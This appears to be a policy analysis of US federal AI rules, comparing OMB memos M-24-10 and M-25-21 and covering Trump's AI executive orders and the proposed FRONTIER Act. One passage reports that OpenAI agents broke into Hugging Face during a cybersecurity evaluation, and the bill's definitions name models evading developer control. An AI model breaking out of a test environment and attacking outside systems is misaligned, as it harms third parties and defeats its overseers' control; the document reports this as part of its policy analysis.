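Government purchasing offered a partial way round this. The White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024) put federal spending on information technology at more than $100 billion in 2023. Under a second memorandum, M-24-18, agencies had to make sure that the AI they bought met the requirements of M-24-10. A vendor that had to document its data and test for bias to win a federal contract might offer the same product to all its customers. But a private hospital that bought it would still have no duty to monitor its performance or hear appeals, and many of the problems that M-24-10 covers arise from how an organisation uses a product after buying it.

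### Did the safeguards slow adoption?

Other critics said the safeguards slowed agencies' adoption of AI. The reported totals give little support for this as a general claim. Agencies reported 710 uses in 2023 and 1,757 in 2024, and only about 13% of the 2024 uses fell under the minimum practices. At the VA, which had the most sensitive uses, the number of systems in operation rose from 40 in January 2024 to 130 in the 2024 inventory.

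These figures don't prove that the safeguards were harmless. Biden's officials had expanded the reporting process, so some of the growth may reflect better counting, and the inventory includes planned and retired systems. Agencies might also have adopted AI faster without the rules. The narrower complaint that the rules delayed some sensitive projects is probably right, since independent evaluation was among the practices for which agencies most often needed more time. Whether a delay was worthwhile depends on what the evaluation found, which the totals don't show.

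### Harm before deployment

People who worry mainly about frontier models objected instead that a rule that starts when somebody uses a system can't prevent harm that happens earlier. This concern was largely theoretical for years. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents harmed an outside company during a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR described the break-in in an August 2026 investigation.

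M-24-10 could not have prevented this even if it had still been in force. It did not apply to private developers. It also exempted agencies from the minimum practices when they were only testing a system in controlled conditions to meet those practices, an exemption that relied on tests staying inside the test environment.

A defender of use-based rules could fairly reply that running an evaluation is itself a use of AI, and that a government could require developers to isolate and monitor their agents during tests. Most tests are harmless, however, so such a rule would need a way to identify the ones that call for strict isolation. Possible criteria include the amount of training compute and the abilities a model has shown in earlier tests. Biden's compute reporting rule would not have been enough either, because it required reports but set no conditions for how developers ran their tests.

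## What the 2025 revocation ended and what returned

Trump dealt with Biden's AI policies in two executive orders, signed three days apart, which people often confuse. The first, Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), was signed on 20 January 2025. It revoked 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110, the 59th on the list. It gives no AI-specific reason for revoking 14110.

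On 23 January, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order set the new policy and gave White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It also required them to review everything agencies had done under the revoked Executive Order 14110, and gave OMB 60 days to revise memo M-24-10 and its companion on purchasing, M-24-18.

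The administration added to the confusion over which order revoked Biden's. Its fact sheet on the second order, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), credited that order with the revocation, as did a December order by Trump, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But the second order describes Biden's as already revoked, and in March 2025 Trump told Congress in a letter, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), that Executive Order 14148 had revoked it.

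In the fact sheet, the White House said Biden's order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". It argued that the requirements on companies developing and deploying AI would stifle innovation and threaten American technological leadership. It also wanted AI to be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

The first complaint is hard to reconcile with what companies had to do. Biden's order placed no direct duties on private companies that only used AI, and BIS had expected the reports to require little work from a handful of developers. The complaint makes more sense as a worry about the future, since BIS was planning a permanent reporting requirement and later officials could have added heavier duties.

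Critics replied that the government was giving up its safeguards. Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* (2025) reported fears that AI would "proliferate unchecked" and said Trump had scrapped protections against biased algorithms, among other things. That was premature, because OMB's protections against such bias were in M-24-10, which stayed in force until April.

### Why only one of the rules lapsed

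According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the revocation nullified Biden's order but did not address what agencies had done under it. This is nearly right, since Trump did not immediately cancel those actions, but he did tell two of his policy advisers to review them and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

Revoking the order ended the Commerce Department's duty to collect reports on compute from AI developers. The Defense Production Act allowed the government to ask companies about their industry, but it didn't require the department to ask AI developers about training runs. BIS had carried out one survey and proposed a permanent rule, but had not finalized it.

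OMB still had to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. Its 2025 replacement for M-24-10 states in a footnote that the AI in Government Act of 2020 "required the issuance of this memorandum". The Act also required OMB to address bias and civil rights, as Friedler and Selbst point out, so the new administration could not omit those subjects entirely.

The statutes required a memorandum, but they don't explain why it kept so much of the old one. They don't list M-24-10's minimum practices, and OMB could probably have met their requirements with a much weaker memorandum. Friedler and Selbst offer several other reasons. The 2022 statute directed OMB to draw on principles from an executive order that Trump had signed in 2020. Some officials, including Lynne Parker of OSTP, had also worked on AI policy under both presidents. And the 2020 Act required public comment on the original memorandum, which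 was a lot of work that nobody would have wanted to repeat.

### How M-25-21 compares with M-24-10

OMB director Russell Vought issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought 2025) told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and adopt AI faster. By Friedler and Selbst's count, it has about 9,700 words, down from about 14,700 in the memo it replaced.

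| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | No system too simple to count | The same |
| Uses that need safeguards | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | High-impact |
| If a use doesn't comply | Stop using it | Stop using it |
| Human review during use | At least once a year | "Periodic", where feasible |
| Notice of adverse decisions | Required for rights-impacting uses | Dropped |
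| Choice to opt out | Where practicable | Dropped, except in some pilots |
| Appeal to a human | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Discrimination | Unlawful discrimination, harmful bias and loss of equity | Unlawful discrimination |
| Extra time to comply | Up to a year, if OMB agreed | No provision |

High-impact AI is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. This category is much the same as the two old ones combined. The list of uses that agencies must presume are high-impact no longer includes election systems or many uses in education, such as detecting cheating and predicting students' progress. An agency might still have to treat one of them as high-impact under the general definition, which includes access to education.

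The list still includes "patient diagnosis, risk assessment, or treatment", so it still covers the VA's patient score. But the presumption is now easier to avoid, because M-25-21 requires the output to be a principal basis for the agency's action, whereas under M-24-10 a listed system only had to "control or significantly influence" the outcome. If nurses also read each patient's file before phoning, the VA could argue that the score is only one consideration.

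The procedure for removing a listed use from the category is also looser. M-24-10 left that decision to the chief AI officer, who had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, another official can make it and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The main text says OMB gets the reasons on request, although a table at the end calls for a yearly report.

The narrower treatment of discrimination may have the largest effect. M-24-10 required agencies to compare how well a system worked for different demographic groups. Vought's memo requires them to look for effects that may violate civil rights law but omits that comparison. Friedler and Selbst note that the words "equity" and "bias" are gone from the text.

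Trump has rejected the disparate impact theory of discrimination, which holds that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. A hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs produced this kind of inequality. An agency that follows the administration's view of the law might not see such a result as a violation, and might not run the test that would reveal it.

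M-25-21 also exempts pilots of "limited scale and duration" from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer approves them, but sets no maximum size or length. But the official who accepts a system's risks must sign the impact assessment, which makes it harder for an agency to say later that nobody was responsible. The Federation of American Scientists fairly describes the model as more flexible and agency-driven. It makes the quality of the safeguards depend even more on each agency than before.

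### What agencies reported in 2026

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the minimum practices for each high-impact use. That was 16 months after M-24-10's original deadline and four months after the latest date to which OMB could have extended it.

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the requirements. The Labor Department, NASA, the VA, the State Department, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency had met them. Others were still finishing or had reclassified some of their AI uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

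The VA's answer is the most encouraging, since it had needed extensions for almost all its sensitive uses in 2024. But agencies are reporting on their own compliance. They could have reclassified uses because the earlier labels were too cautious, or to avoid the compliance work. When an agency decides that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, it must publish a summary of its reasons, so outsiders can check at least some of these decisions.

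In December 2025, OMB issued another memorandum, M-26-04, directing agencies to use their contracts to require that the large language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. It did not replace M-25-21's safeguards.

### Frontier oversight returns

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, revived the idea of a compute threshold by introducing the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers to put any system trained with more than 10^26 operations through an Energy Department evaluation programme before deploying it, whereas Biden's rule had required only reports.

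On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which uses a capability test instead of a compute threshold. The order gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

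Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies and can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. These partners may also get the model before the public does. Developers and officials can choose them together, so that operators of critical infrastructure have time to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools.

The arrangement is voluntary, so a developer can decline to show the government a model. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models.

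The order avoids one of Hooker's main objections to compute thresholds, since officials measure what a model can do instead of how much computation went into it. But, like Hooker's proposed index, the tests give no notice before training. The threshold is also classified, so outsiders can't judge whether it is set at the right level. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order's tests reflect that focus on cybersecurity and don't cover biological abilities.

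### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a much more detailed proposal, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It returns to the number in Biden's order, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other substantial changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. BIS's proposal, which used a single training run as the trigger, left open whether such later work counted.

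A company that passes only the compute threshold has just the lightest duties. Heavier duties also depend on the revenue and AI spending of the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Test | Main duties, added to those above |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
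| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year; register with the government |
| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Have a licensed outside body assess its safety at least every six months |

Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run at the compute threshold would cost about $70 million. A company could therefore cross the threshold while spending far less than the $1 billion that would make it a large developer. It would have to describe its model and report serious incidents, but would not need an auditor. This arrangement is close to the "initial filter" that Heim and Koessler recommended.

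In the yearly audit, an auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, which could be weak, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. In the six-monthly assessment, a licensed body called an independent verification organization judges whether the company's precautions are good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk for a new model, so much would depend on the verifier's judgement.

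Each developer would also choose its own verifier, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient. Obernolte's bill includes conflict-of-interest rules to counter this. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

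- gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes harm that builds up through many small decisions. If a hospital used a frontier model to rank patients and thousands of them got too little help as a result, there would be no single incident and probably none of the listed kinds of conduct. The duty to report incidents is broader, because "loss of control" of a frontier model counts even if nobody is hurt. If the bill had been law in July 2026, it could have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in, provided the agents were running on a model above the threshold.

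According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could challenge the order in court, and breaking it would cost up to $10 million a day. Safety advocates had complained that Biden's rule gave officials no such power.

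The thresholds are less adaptable, because the official in charge could raise them but not lower them. If better training methods or distillation produced dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the law.

The bill doesn't revive the lower threshold for biology either. A frontier model must be trained on a broad data set and designed for general use, so a specialised protein model would not qualify however much computation its training used. The bill covers help with biological weapons only when it comes from a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

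### The September accord

The White House went further on outside checks on 29 September 2026, again by agreement, when AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The accord's commitments, which include outside audits, are voluntary, so it lacks the FRONTIER Act's proposed penalties of up to $1 million a day for missing an audit.

### Deployers and state law

These measures do little for people affected by ordinary AI systems. A private hospital, landlord or employer that only uses AI would have no new duties under the FRONTIER Act, even if the system ran on a frontier model. The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to somebody else.

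Rep. Trahan's office says the bill's thresholds are meant to reach "the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk". The bill leaves other harms to existing law and the states, so whether its narrow scope is a problem depends partly on what states remain free to do.

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state law, therefore matters to both kinds of rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, states could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of this kind of law. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. For example, a state could require a private hospital to test its patient score for bias.

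Other federal proposals and actions could limit states' power to regulate AI. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Trump had already told the Justice Department in his December 2025 order to challenge state AI laws in court. The department then joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which applies to deployed systems. If courts strike down such laws, the FRONTIER Act would not replace them, and M-25-21 would still cover only the federal government's own use of AI.
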